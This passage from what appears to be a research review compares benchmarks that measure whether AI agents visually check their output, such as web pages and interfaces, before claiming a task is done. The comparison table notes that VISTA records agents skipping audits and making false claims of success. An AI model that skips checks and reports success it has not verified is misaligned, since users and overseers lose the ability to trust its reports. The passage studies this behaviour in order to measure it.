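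In the study, showing a model the tool's description while forbidding its use lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL, compared with not mentioning the tool. A control without a tool should therefore leave out the description too. A repair also doesn't prove that the crop was useful. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the repairs independently, and all agreed that the tool use was sensible in 93% of Qwen3-VL's repairs but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

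### What current benchmarks record

Agent benchmarks mostly cover the first step, whether the agent looked. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on visual software faults, has one of the strictest definitions of looking. It counts a check after an edit only if the edited version is running, the agent exercises the relevant behaviour, and the agent receives the resulting view of the interface before submitting. For the final edit, all of this must happen after the last substantive change. In the 116 attempts that included edits and let agents work with both the code and the interface, agents saw the relevant behaviour before their first edit in 83 and did not in 32. The order was unclear in the remaining attempt.

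Other benchmarks define the stages of a run differently. *Bowerbird* (2026) divides the building of a website into perception, coding and verification. Coding starts at the first edit, and verification starts at the first rendering or test after that. A command-line test counts as verification just as a screenshot does, so these stages show when checking began but not whether the agent looked at the page. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a check only after the agent has a complete first solution, and the annotator may not use the final score. The rule about the score is worth copying, since an annotator who knows that a page is faulty may judge the agent's check more harshly.

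*HumanCLAW* (2026), a test of models that control a simulated body, separates having a target in view from noticing it. The target counts as in view if it covers at least 100 pixels of a 512 by 512 image, whether or not the model mentions it. In 38% of failed attempts, the model searched incoherently and never had the target in view. A page test could use a similar threshold to decide whether a capture contains the fault.

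The next table compares these records with studies of what models see once they have an image.

| Work | What it records | What that record can't show |
|---|---|---|
| *VISTA* | Design images opened, audits skipped, false claims of success | Whether the model could have seen a fault it missed |
| *CUA-SWE* | Views of the interface before the first edit and after the last | Why an agent that looked still missed something |
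| *Bowerbird* | When perception, coding and verification begin | Whether the check used an image |
| Sun and colleagues | Faults found on unmarked pages and named in marked boxes | Whether an agent would have opened its own page |
| Ge and colleagues | The cheapest second look that repairs a failure | Whether the model would have found the place itself |
| Lyu and colleagues | Answers after a false statement | Whether agents form such false beliefs in real work |

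Combining figures from different rows doesn't fill the gaps, because the models, pages and faults differ. One benchmark's rate of skipped views and another's recall don't show how often a particular agent would fail to look at a fault that it would also have missed if it had looked.

The harness also affects the results. In *VISTA*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's joint score rose across four successive versions of Claude Code. Running one model in two harnesses would show how much the harness affects whether the model looks at its output. From the compulsory view onwards, the stepwise test controls which images the model receives, so results from those steps should vary less between harnesses than results from the free run.
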